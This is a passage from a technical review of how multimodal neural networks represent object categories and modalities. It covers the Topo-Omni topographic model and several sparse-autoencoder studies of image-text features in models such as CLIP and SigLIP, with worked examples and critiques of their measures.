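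In one region on the left side of the brain, Cortinovis and colleagues found that areas preferring hands overlapped with areas preferring tools in the 18 volunteers they scanned, although hands are body parts and tools are inanimate. The researchers attribute the overlap to action, since people use hands and tools to act on other things. In the network, tools occurred with hands no more often than other holdable objects did (0.59 for both). Another network, trained to recognise actions in videos, also showed no organisation by action. In these image networks, the animate/inanimate division was therefore much stronger than any grouping by action, at least for body parts and objects.

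Adding furniture and vehicles to the animals and tools in a crossed set would show whether a unit prefers tools or merely anything inanimate.

### Topo-Omni

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying category and modality in the units of one network. The researchers built their model, Topo-Omni, from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which has a vision encoder and an audio encoder of 32 layers each. Both encoders feed a 36-layer language model that also takes text. The researchers gave every unit a position on one flat sheet, with the vision encoder beside the audio encoder and the language model above them.

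They then trained the network with an extra term, the spatial loss, that rewards nearby units for responding alike. For each pair of units in a small neighbourhood, they calculated

- *r*, the correlation between the two units' responses over many segments of video
- *d*, their proximity, equal to 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between them on the sheet)

The loss for the neighbourhood is

spatial loss = ½ × (1 − the correlation between *r* and *d* over all pairs)

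Suppose three units lie in a row at positions 0, 1 and 4. The distances between them are 1, 3 and 4, so the proximities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. If the closest pair's responses correlate at 0.8, the next pair's at 0.2 and the most distant pair's at 0.1, the loss is almost 0. If the correlations of the closest and most distant pairs are swapped, the loss is 0.86.

At each training step, the researchers averaged this loss over 100 randomly placed neighbourhoods, multiplied it by 20 and added it to an ordinary captioning loss. The original Qwen model generated the captions for the 4,364 training videos, and training on these captions kept Topo-Omni's abilities close to the original's. Neither loss used category labels or brain data.

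### Category clusters in the vision encoder

To find selective units, AlKhamissi and colleagues used videos of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written words, each with an unrelated soundtrack. They chose units with some of the videos and measured their responses on others. The vision encoder had a cluster for each category:

| Preferred category | Compared with | Units | *d*′ | Correlation with the matching brain region |
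|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | objects | 339 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Bodies | objects | 309 | 0.21 | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Scenes | objects | 353 | 0.21 | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Written words | objects | 261 | 0.19 | 0.61 (not significant) |
| Objects | words | 301 | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The last column compares average responses to ten kinds of visual and auditory stimulus in the network and in six people. The preferences are weak. Even the value for faces is below Dipani and Ratan Murty's threshold of 0.58 standard deviations, although the stimuli differ. AlKhamissi and colleagues report extremely small p-values for these preferences, but their tests treat every unit as independent evidence. The spatial loss trains neighbouring units to respond alike, so hundreds of units in one cluster provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent units would.

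The clusters are also weaker evidence about the network's own organisation than they appear to be on the map. When the researchers trained a second version on the same videos without the spatial loss, it had about as many selective units, with preferences of similar strength, but they were scattered across the sheet. The spatial loss therefore determined where the selective units were but wasn't needed for them to develop their preferences.

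### The animal cluster

AlKhamissi and colleagues also searched for categories that no one had specified in advance. They cut films into two-second segments, grouped the segments by meaning using a separate model's embeddings, and used Topo-Omni's responses to decide when to stop dividing the groups. They then checked whether the groups produced distinct responses in brain scans of 83 people who had watched the same films. One group, of animals including snakes, birds and primates, matched activity mainly in the right prefrontal cortex.

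This is weak evidence for an animal category, because all 135 segments in the group came from one nature film. The segments may also have shared music, narration, colours or camera style. The method also made segments from the same film more alike, because each segment's embedding included everything in the film up to that point. And because the segments had both pictures and sound, the result can't show whether the network grouped animals by sight, by sound or by both. A fairer test would use several unrelated films of animals, matched films of tools, and a silent version of each film.

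### Suppressing and driving face units

The interventions provide stronger evidence that the network uses its face units. For each category, the researchers subtracted the average response to all other categories from the average response to that category. Adding the resulting direction to the activity of the selected units pushes them towards the category, and subtracting it suppresses the category.

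Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision encoder reduced the model's accuracy at identifying faces to near zero, while its accuracy for bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects reduced face identification only modestly. Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every stimulus, whatever the video showed. Driving the units for other categories had similar but much weaker effects.

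AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the face units are both necessary and sufficient for the model to perceive a face. Their results support a causal role for these units. Other researchers have silenced units in self-supervised networks, but this method subtracts a face direction, which pushes the units away from faces and could do more damage than switching them off. Pushing an equal number of randomly chosen units equally hard would show how much of the effect depends on the choice of units. The effects for bodies, scenes and objects may be weaker simply because those units have weaker preferences and so were pushed less.

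### How much the separate encoders explain

The audio encoder showed negligible selectivity for faces, bodies, scenes, objects or written words, even though the videos had sound. The vision encoder showed no selectivity for speech. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare this to the human brain, where visual and auditory cortex each have their own selective regions.

In Topo-Omni, this separation follows almost entirely from how the base model's components are connected. The audio encoder receives only sound, with no input from the vision encoder or the language model. The soundtracks were unrelated to the pictures, so the audio encoder had no information about whether a video showed a face or an object. An untrained copy of the network would give the same result. The voice test used only sound, so the vision encoder received no input, while the language and reasoning tests sent text straight to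 the language model.

Suppressing units in the vision encoder can't affect recognition from a written name or a recording, because text and sound don't pass through it. Any resulting deficit for faces would therefore appear only in pictures, so that pattern wouldn't support the modality hypothesis.

The two hypotheses make different predictions about the language model because it receives all three modalities. AlKhamissi and colleagues searched the whole sheet and found units in the language model that preferred particular visual categories, as well as a cluster that preferred human voices. But no category in their localizers appeared in more than one modality, so they couldn't test whether the same units prefer a category in both pictures and sounds.

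A suitable test would give the language model pictures, names and recordings of animals and of a second category, and measure each unit's category preference separately in each modality. The recordings in the voice experiment already include animal calls and vehicle noises, though AlKhamissi and colleagues used both only as examples of sounds that aren't human voices. Adding matching pictures and names would create a small crossed design with two categories and three modalities. Running the same stimuli through a model with one shared encoder would show whether units still divide by modality when the architecture doesn't separate the inputs from the start.

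## Using sparse autoencoders to find shared and single-modality features

Measuring one unit at a time works best if each concept has its own unit, but a network can represent more concepts than it has units. Here is how two units could represent three concepts:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Hammer | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Violin | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A localizer would find a dog unit and a hammer unit but no violin unit, even though the direction (−0.5, −0.87) identifies violins just as well. Researchers call this way of representing three concepts with two units superposition. It works only if few concepts are present at once, because equal amounts of all three add up to (0, 0).

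*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) sets out the assumption behind this picture, the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every embedding is a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, and the directions in that set are nearly at right angles to one another. A layer with 1,000 units can have at most 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. The hypothesis may not hold for every concept. The days of the week, for example, seem to need more than one dimension.

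### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns these directions from a large sample of a layer's embeddings, without any labels for category or modality. It processes an embedding *x* in three steps:

1. The encoder calculates a pre-activation for each feature *i*: *aᵢ* = *wᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is a list of weights and *bᵢ* a constant.
2. The sparsity step sets most of these values to zero. The ReLU version removes negative values. TopK keeps only the *K* largest values for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some inputs get more features than others. The values that remain are the activations *zᵢ*.
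3. The decoder rebuilds the embedding by multiplying each feature's direction *dᵢ* by its activation and adding up the results: *x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise a loss:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ × (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed embedding. The second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. TopK autoencoders can omit the second term because they limit the number of active features directly.

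Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions in the table and also uses them as encoder weights. A dog photograph whose embedding is (2, 0) gets pre-activations of 2 for dog, −1 for hammer and −1 for violin. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), so one feature reconstructs the embedding perfectly.

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its features may omit information the network uses. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on LLaVA-NeXT, which feeds images into a language model. Replacing the image tokens' activations with reconstructions slightly reduced the model's accuracy on question-answering benchmarks, but replacing every token's activations reduced it almost to chance. They think this happened because the autoencoders had learned mainly from captions,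 while the benchmarks used more complex questions.

### The modality score and the bridge score

The modality score measures how a feature's activity divides between images and text:

modality score = mean activation on images ÷ (mean activation on images + mean activation on text)

The means include inputs that don't activate the feature. The score is 1 if only images activate the feature, 0 if only text does, and 0.5 if both activate it equally.

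A feature with a score of 0.5 could still have different meanings in the two modalities. For example, it could respond to photographs of dogs and to the word "hammer". In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) propose a score that detects this problem. They use a separate model to measure the similarity between every image and every text that activate the feature, then average the results, giving more weight to stronger activations. The score is zero if the feature responds to only one modality.

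Two single-modality features can also work as a pair, for example one for photographs of dogs and one for captions about dogs. The bridge score measures this for an image feature *i* and a text feature *j*:

bridge score = mean of (*zᵢ* on the image × *zⱼ* on its caption) × (*dᵢ*·*dⱼ*)

The mean covers all matching pairs of images and captions. Suppose one pair in 20 is about dogs, and the two features are active together only on those pairs, with activations of 0.6 and 0.5. The mean product is then 0.3 ÷ 20 = 0.015. If the similarity of the features' directions is 0.4, the bridge score is 0.015 × 0.4 = 0.006. The bridge scores of all possible feature pairs add up to the average similarity between the reconstructed images and their captions, so each score is one feature pair's contribution to that similarity.

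Two features that are active on nearly every input can get a high bridge score whatever the images and captions are about. Subtracting the score calculated for mismatched images and captions would remove this effect.

### Single-modality features in four models

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues introduced the bridge score in *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces*. They trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from the vision-language models CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. They used 600,000 embeddings of photographs and captions from MSCOCO and scaled each embedding to length 1. They compared five methods for finding directions and chose BatchTopK, which reconstructed the embeddings slightly better than the others for a given number of active features.

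In all four models, the modality scores clustered near 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. The division was sharper when the researchers weighted each feature by its average activation. Almost all the activation came from features that respond to only one modality.

The directions of the features complicate this apparently strong support for the modality hypothesis. Papadimitriou and colleagues projected all the embeddings onto each direction and measured how well the result separated images from text. Many directions barely separated them, with accuracy near 50%, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. They conclude that these features largely encode meaning that the two modalities share, even though only one modality activates them.

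The bridge scores seem to support this conclusion. In CLIP, for example, a text feature for bananas had high bridge scores with image features for bananas on a table or in someone's hand. A single image feature, such as one for surfboards, often had high scores with a group of related text features.

But an accuracy near 50% is only limited evidence that a feature has the same meaning in both modalities. Most of the features near 50% had low average activation, while many of the most active features identified the modality almost perfectly. A feature for a rare concept also scores near 50%, even if the concept occurs in only one modality. Suppose a feature has a value of 1 for the 1% of photographs that show a yak, and 0 for all other photographs and all text. The best cutoff classifies the yak photographs and all the text correctly but gets the other 99% of photographs wrong, so its accuracy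 is 50.5%.

A direction can also be at right angles to the modality gap without being shared. Units 2 and 3 in Case B are examples.

### How a cutoff exaggerates small differences

Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that the sparsity step can make a feature respond to a single modality even if its direction barely distinguishes images from text. Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 1.2 for images and 1.0 for text. If the sparsity step keeps both values, the modality score is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 1.0) = 0.55, and the feature looks shared. If the step instead sets everything below 1.1 to zero, the score becomes 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0) = 1.0, and the feature looks specific to images.

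The modality gap could explain the initial difference. A direction almost perpendicular to the gap still has a small component along it, and if the gap is large, that may be enough to put images above the cutoff and text below it.

The pre-activations in this example never vary, so the direction would identify the modality every time, unlike the directions near 50%. With more realistic variation, the effect depends on how often the feature is active. If the pre-activations follow bell curves with the same spread in both modalities, and the image average is half a standard deviation higher, the direction identifies the modality only 60% of the time. With a cutoff three standard deviations above the text average, the feature is active for 0.62% of images and 0.13% of texts, which gives it a modality score of 0.82.

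By contrast, if a feature is active for half of all images and no text, its direction must identify the modality at least 75% of the time, because applying the cutoff classifies all the text and half the images correctly. So the cutoff can explain why rare features respond mostly to one modality, but it can't make a common feature respond to only one modality unless the feature's direction also separates the two.

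These figures apply to a fixed cutoff and an encoder that uses the feature's own direction. With TopK, the cutoff depends on the other features, so a feature can also be set to zero on text inputs because more features respond strongly to text.

Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate the effect with a diagram but do not measure how many features it accounts for. A researcher could check this by comparing each feature's pre-activations for images and text before the sparsity step. If they differ by only a fraction of a standard deviation but the feature's modality score is near 1, that would suggest the cutoff produced the score.

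### Stability across training runs

If the features belong to the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same embeddings should find them too. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this with five autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. Each had 4,096 features and learned from the same SigLIP 2 embeddings. For every two autoencoders, the researchers paired the features one to one so that the paired directions matched as closely as possible, then averaged the similarity of the pairs:

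stability = (1/*c*) × sum of (*dᵢ* · its partner in the other autoencoder)

Here *c* is the number of features, and a stability of 1 means that both autoencoders found the same directions. Stability was only 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but it was 0.92 over the 512 most active features from each run, which accounted for about 99% of all activation. These figures imply that the other 3,584 features had an average similarity of about 0.05 at most, so they were almost unrelated from run to run.

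Some of the unstable features responded to coherent but rare subjects, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, so an unstable feature isn't necessarily meaningless. The stable features included common properties such as "red". In a study of categories, a feature for one particular animal is likely to be rare in a general collection of photographs, and so may be unstable. Training the autoencoder on more examples of animals and tools might make more of these features stable.

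The researchers also varied the ratio of images to texts in seven steps, from 5:1 to 1:5. Increasing either modality's share produced more features for that modality. The most active features stayed in similar positions on a two-dimensional map of the directions. The percentage of features that respond only to images therefore depends partly on the training data, so it is safer to report how much of the total activation those features account for.

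Two features with similar directions may still do different things, because they may be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matching features have the same effect in two image encoders, DINOv2 and the SigLIP image encoder. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer and recorded the change in the encoder's output, then did the same with the matching feature from another seed. The error was the squared distance between the two changes, divided by the squared size of the first. A pair passed if its error was at most 0.25, which is the error when the second change has the same direction as the first but half its size.

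Each of the three experiments had 2,560 pairs, and the proportion that passed ranged from 12% to 70%. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or matched features to an autoencoder with random directions. Matched features therefore have much more similar effects than chance would produce, but even in the experiment with the highest pass rate, 30% of pairs didn't have nearly the same effect. Li's sample wasn't limited to the most active features, and the autoencoders learned from only 4,000 images, so these results don't contradict the 0.92. They do suggest using a second autoencoder to repeat any experiment that removes features.

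### Features at different layers

Papadimitriou and colleagues studied the spaces in which models compare images with text. In a multimodal language model, the proportion of shared features can change from layer to layer. Rajaram and colleagues trained autoencoders on five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, using a mixture of image and text tokens. They found that image and text representations were largely separate but became increasingly shared in deeper layers.

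They also tried to change what the model reported seeing by adding a direction to its image tokens. For each of 50 random pairs of object classes, they chose one class as the target and subtracted the other class's average image embedding from the target's. Adding this difference moved the model's descriptions towards the target class. Directions computed from the class names worked no better than random ones. This fits their finding that image and text representations are largely separate, although a direction taken from a single name may also be a poor estimate of the class.

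In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis with text and speech. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens that activated it most. They labelled the feature audio if at least 80% of these tokens were speech, text if at most 20% were, and mixed otherwise. Mixed features made up 42.6% of the total at the model's input, 47.3% at layer 12 and only 4.1% at layer 20, where 74.3% were audio features. They attribute the shift to the model preparing its speech output, so a model that only describes images might not show the same pattern.

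Many of the mixed features may not have had one clear meaning. Koriagin and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether the description predicted which new examples would activate it. At layer 20, descriptions scored 0.92 for text features, 0.65 for audio features and 0.56 for mixed features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low score for mixed features could mean that they combine unrelated things, or that what they have in common is hard to put into words.

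### Adding category to the modality score

The modality score contains no information about category. A feature with a score of 1 might respond to every photograph, only to photographs of animals, or only to dark photographs. To learn about category, a researcher needs to run a crossed set of stimuli through the network and the autoencoder, then calculate a second score within each modality:

category score = mean activation on animals ÷ (mean activation on animals + mean activation on tools)

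A feature that responds to both modalities gets two category scores, one for photographs and one for words. It counts as a shared animal feature only if both are high. Sorting the features by modality and category then gives a table like this one, with invented counts for two networks:

| Active on | Network 1: animals | Network 1: tools | Network 1: no preference | Network 2: animals | Network 2: tools | Network 2: no preference |
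|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 5 | 5 | 90 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Text only | 5 | 5 | 90 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The two networks have the same number of features in each modality group, so their modality scores could be identical. But few features in Network 1 distinguish animals from tools, while most in Network 2 do. A researcher who looked only at modality scores would conclude that the two networks are organised the same way.

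Most features in Network 2 respond to one category in one modality, so the table alone can't show whether the modalities share a representation of category. The modalities share some category structure if the image features for animals are more similar in direction to the text features for animals than to the text features for tools. As with distances between photographs and words, this comparison should leave out pairs of features for the same concept.

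The cutoff can exaggerate differences between categories as well as between modalities. A feature with slightly higher pre-activations for animals than for tools could respond only to animals, so the pre-activations are worth checking here too.

Features may also be narrower than a category. One that responds only to dogs would get a perfect category score for animals, even though it doesn't respond to the other 24 animals in the set. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, measured breadth using the WordNet hierarchy. They listed the ImageNet classes that activate a feature and found the smallest WordNet group that contains them all. The feature's coverage is the share of that group's classes that activate it. A feature that responds to every kind of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1, while one that responds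 only to one kind of whale and to hammers has a coverage near 0, because the smallest group containing both includes many other classes.

Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with none of the 61,440 original units and 6 of 491,520 random directions. Any feature that responds to a single class gets a coverage of 1, so many of the 479 may not represent broad categories. But one late layer had 90 features that perfectly covered a group of classes, such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments or warships. The comparison with the original units may be somewhat unfair, because units that are almost always active respond to too many classes to score well.

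DINOv2 takes only images, so this experiment couldn't compare modalities. Olson and colleagues compared them in LLaVA-1.5 by asking the model to define a concept ("What is a clock?") and to describe a photograph of the same thing. For nearly every class they examined, many of the same features were active in both tasks. However, they recorded the features for the photograph while the model was writing its description, so the overlap may show only that the model wrote about the same concept both times.

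Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, come closer to combining the two scores. For 5,000 features of LLaVA-NeXT, they had another model write one description from the images that most activated a feature and another from the texts that most activated it. They counted the feature as multimodal if the similarity between the descriptions reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, they found 2,291 textual, 470 visual and 132 multimodal features. The multimodal count depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 249 features with both descriptions, 223 were multimodal at 0.7 and 23 at 0.9.

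Lanza and colleagues also classified the visual descriptions, but not the textual ones, as scene, object, part, material, texture or colour. These types don't separate animals from tools, since both would count as objects. No published study appears to have scored the same features for category in both modalities and cross-tabulated the results. Such a table would also depend on the type of autoencoder. When *From Flat to Hierarchical* used an autoencoder that picks features one at a time, the modality scores for CLIP were spread much more evenly between 0 and 1.

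## Why different sparse autoencoders give different answers

The type of autoencoder matters because different autoencoders can write the same embeddings as different sums of features. This has led to a dispute about CLIP and similar models. Papadimitriou and colleagues found mainly single-modality features, linked in pairs by their bridge scores. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that shared features carry what images and text have in common, and that a standard autoencoder obscures this. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can represent one concept along different directions in images and text, so forcing both into one feature distorts them.

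### Two descriptions of the same embeddings

Suppose a photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.76, 0.65, 0) and the word "dog" has (0.76, 0, 0.65). Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58. Here are two sets of features, or dictionaries, that reconstruct both embeddings perfectly:

| | Split dictionary | Shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (0.76, 0.65, 0) and (0.76, 0, 0.65) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) |
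| Active on the photograph | first | first and second |
| Active on the word | second | first and third |
| Shared features | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| What remains without single-modality features | nothing | (0.76, 0, 0) for both inputs |

The split dictionary needs only one active feature per input, so a strict limit on active features favours it. The shared dictionary needs two.

The last row matters most for the dispute because the same network would give opposite results depending on the dictionary. Removing the single-modality features from the shared dictionary makes the representations of the photograph and the word identical, while removing them from the split dictionary leaves no features to match.

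### The equal-energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues choose between such dictionaries by assuming that a feature for a truly shared concept has the same energy (average squared activation) in images as in text. This assumption is plausible for the main subject of a photograph, but less so for things that captions tend to omit. If photographs of kitchens often contain a cup that no caption mentions, a shared feature for cups will have more energy in images than in text.

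To apply the assumption, they add an alignment term to the autoencoder's loss:

loss = reconstruction error − β × average similarity of matching codes

A code is the list of feature activations for one input. The similarity is the cosine between the codes of an image and its caption. In the dog example, this similarity is 0 for the split dictionary and 0.58 for the shared one, so the extra term favours the shared dictionary.

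The term is stricter than the assumption. A feature that responded to photographs of dogs and to the word "hammer" could have equal energy in both modalities, but it would not make matching codes more similar. The term also gives the autoencoder information about which caption belongs to which image, which a standard autoencoder never receives.

The strength β needs careful tuning. In CLIP, values below 0.0001 had almost no effect, while values above 0.001 produced features that were active on every input. Such features make matching codes similar without representing anything. Dhimoïla and colleagues used the largest β that lowered the explained variance by less than 0.05, and saw no always-active features at that setting. This rule pushes the dictionary as far towards shared features as the limit on reconstruction loss allows.

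Tests of the method used artificial embeddings with known features, whose similarities were made to resemble those of CLIP embeddings. In one set, each shared concept had almost exactly the same direction in both modalities, as the assumption requires, while in the other set the directions differed. Matching accuracy measures how closely the activations of the learned features follow those of the true ones, where 1 is perfect. The distance measures how far the learned directions are from the true ones.

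| Artificial data | Measure | Standard autoencoder | Aligned autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds | Matching accuracy | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Assumption holds | Distance | 0.396 | 0.184 |
| Assumption fails | Matching accuracy | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Assumption fails | Distance | 0.197 | 0.185 |

When the true features were shared across modalities, the standard autoencoder learned false single-modality features instead. Finding many single-modality features in a real network is therefore weak evidence that the network itself separates the modalities. When the assumption failed, the alignment term did little harm and did not produce false shared features.

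The aligned autoencoder's score of 0.52 is still far from perfect. Both autoencoders also had the correct number of features and the correct number of active features per input. Nobody knows either number for a real network.

### Results on six models

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained both versions on a million images and captions from LAION, a web dataset. The autoencoders used matching pursuit, which picks the feature that best fits an embedding, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what is left. Each dictionary had eight times as many features as the embedding had coordinates, with 20 active per input.

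To summarise the bridge scores, they divided the total score of all pairs that include at least one shared feature by the total score of pairs in which both features are single-modality. This report calls the result the alignment ratio. The table also shows the modality gap and the accuracy of matching images with captions among 256 candidates, before and after they removed the aligned autoencoder's single-modality features.

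| Model | Alignment ratio, standard → aligned | Gap, before → after removal | Matching (%), before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.33 → 4.23 | 0.72 → 0.04 | 88.2 → 76.0 |
| CLIP, large | 1.57 → 4.09 | 0.71 → 0.05 | 90.9 → 89.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 → 16.02 | 0.52 → 0.06 | 95.2 → 93.3 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 8.74 → 16.58 | 0.63 → 0.07 | 96.4 → 96.4 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 → 2.18 | 0.97 → 0.03 | 90.7 → 90.1 |
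| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 → 1.48 | 1.08 → 0.05 | 30.7 → 31.3 |

The gap nearly disappeared in every model. Dhimoïla and colleagues say that closing it did not harm performance. This is fair for five of the models on this dataset, but the smaller CLIP lost 12 percentage points. On MSCOCO, which the autoencoders were not trained on, every model lost between 3 and 10 points. Accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs rose slightly on average.

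These comparisons start from reconstructed embeddings, which had already lost a lot of information. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 60% with the original embeddings and 35% with the reconstructions. The results therefore apply only to the part of each embedding that the autoencoder captured, and the missing part could contain more single-modality information.

The claim that shared features carry the entire alignment is also too strong. An alignment ratio of 16.58 means that pairs with a shared feature contribute 94% of the total bridge score, but SigLIP 2's ratio of 1.48 means they contribute only 60%. Even these percentages are high, because a pair counts towards the shared total even if only one of its features is shared. The definition of "shared" is also broad, since it includes any feature with at least 5% of its energy in each modality. A feature could therefore have 19 times as much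 energy in images as in text and still qualify. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that the exact threshold matters little, because most features either have nearly all their energy in one modality or split it almost evenly.

They also found that the single-modality features with the most energy were near copies of one another, with cosines above 0.9, and that no two were ever active on the same input. Together, these features acted like a single constant signal for "image" or "text". Counting single-modality features can therefore overstate how many concepts are specific to one modality, because many of the features may all represent the modality gap.

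Other single-modality features had more content. Some responded to badly cropped images or to lists of names in text, which fits the idea that they represent properties of the modality. But one image-only feature responded to sports, which captions also mention, so it looks more like half of a concept that the autoencoder split by modality.

Removing single-modality features reduced the difference between CLIP's image and text embeddings more than centring each modality did. After either method, a linear decoder couldn't tell the two kinds of embedding apart. A second classifier, which used each embedding's distance to its tenth-nearest image, still identified the modality 99% of the time after centring, but only 63% of the time after feature removal (chance is 50%). The difference between images and text in CLIP is therefore more than a constant offset. However, centring raised matching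 accuracy by an average of 1 point, while feature removal lowered it by an average of 2.6.

### When a concept has two directions

Lee and colleagues tested whether images and text use the same directions. They trained one autoencoder on image embeddings from MSCOCO and another on text embeddings, so neither had to fit both modalities. They then calculated how strongly each image feature's activation correlated with each text feature's across matching image-caption pairs. A high correlation suggests that the two features represent the same concept.

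In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine distance between their directions (1 minus the cosine) was 0.42. For a pair that responded to policemen, the distance was 0.50. Pairs with higher correlations tended to have smaller distances, but even for pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more, the distances did not cluster near zero. The pattern was similar in MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, and in larger versions of all four models.

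A distance of 0.42 means a cosine of 0.58, as in the dog example, where the two modalities have different directions for "dog" but share a component that is enough to match them. The two research teams' findings are therefore compatible.

Some of the measured distance may have causes other than the concept itself. The two baseball features have a correlation of 0.67, so they could still differ in meaning. For example, one might respond to baseball fields and the other to any mention of the sport. Features also vary between training runs, so a useful baseline would be the distance between matching features from two autoencoders trained on the same images with different random seeds.

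The modality gap could also contribute. In Case A, the photograph of the dog and the word "dog" have a cosine of −0.8, and centring each modality raises it to 1. Lee and colleagues prove that directions must differ for at least one concept whenever matching embeddings aren't identical. But their formula has no constant term for each modality, so the offset in Case A would count as a difference between concepts. The autoencoders in their experiments do include constants, which can absorb an offset but aren't guaranteed to absorb all of it.

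### How dictionary size changes the count

Lee and colleagues also worked out which dictionary gives the lowest reconstruction error. Suppose there are *n* concepts, each with one direction for images and another for text, and inputs are so sparse that each contains a single concept. An autoencoder with at least 2*n* features can use a separate feature for each direction and reconstruct every input perfectly. If it instead uses one feature for both directions of a concept, the best feature lies halfway between them. When the cosine between the two directions is 0.58, that feature recovers (1 + 0.58) ÷ 2 = 79% of each embedding's squared length and loses 21%. Minimising reconstruction error alone therefore splits the concept into two features, even though more than half of each embedding's squared length lies along a component common to both modalities.

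With fewer than 2*n* features, some directions have to share a feature. The lowest error comes from merging directions that lie close together, whether or not they have the same meaning. Merging two directions whose cosine is *c* gives a total squared error of 1 − *c*.

The effect on counts can be large. Suppose there are only two concepts, dog and horse, and the cosine between them is 0.7 within each modality. In Network X, the cosine between a concept's image and text directions is 0.58, and in Network Y it is 0.8. These are the best dictionaries of three sizes:

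| Number of features | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | dog photographs, horse photographs, "dog", "horse" | dog photographs, horse photographs, "dog", "horse" |
| 2 | animal photographs, animal words | dogs in both modalities, horses in both modalities |
| 1 | animals in both modalities | animals in both modalities |

With two features, merging by modality gives a loss of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 in either network. Merging by concept gives a loss of 0.42 + 0.42 = 0.84 in Network X but only 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 in Network Y. This difference between the networks appears only with two features. With four, both seem to be organised by modality, and with one, both seem to have a shared category.

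A count of shared features means little unless we also know the size of the dictionary and the variety of the data. A dictionary of 8,192 features is large for 1,000 concepts and small for 100,000, so training it on a narrower collection of pictures could by itself increase the number of split concepts. The relevant size is the number of features in use, because features that are never active don't help with reconstruction. A fair comparison of two networks requires dictionaries of several sizes for each.

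The proof only covers the case where each input activates one feature. This excludes the shared dictionary in the dog example, which reconstructs both embeddings perfectly with two active features. Real autoencoders allow more active features, which may make sharing easier. Lee and colleagues trained a single autoencoder with 8,192 features on CLIP's image and text representations, and used its codes to match MSCOCO images with captions. The correct caption came first 3.0% of the time with 16 active features, 6.1% with 32 and 9.8% with 64. However, codes with more active features also contain more information, so better matching doesn't prove that there is more sharing.

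Dhimoïla and colleagues compared several types of autoencoder on CLIP at two settings, with these alignment ratios:

| Autoencoder | 8 features per coordinate, 20 active | 64 features per coordinate, 50 active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 1.71 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching pursuit, aligned | 4.23 | 2.69 |

At the first setting, the standard autoencoders alone give ratios from 0.33 to 1.98 on the same embeddings. Depending on the autoencoder, a researcher could conclude that single-modality pairs carry three quarters of the alignment or one third. The larger dictionaries mostly gave higher ratios, although the proof would suggest more splitting. But the number of active features also rose, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of dictionary size.

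### What alignment penalties cost

Lee and colleagues also analysed what happens when an alignment term is added to the loss. For one concept with a cosine of *c* between its image and text directions, a term like the one for equal energy merges the two features once its strength exceeds

2 × (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + *c*)

This threshold is 0.53 for a cosine of 0.58 and 0.11 for a cosine of 0.9. At a strength of 0.2, the dictionary would have two single-modality features for the concept with a cosine of 0.58 but one shared feature for the concept with a cosine of 0.9. Raising the strength would increase the number of shared features even if the network stayed the same. These values aren't comparable with a β of 0.0001, because the simplified formula covers one concept and uses activations on a different scale.

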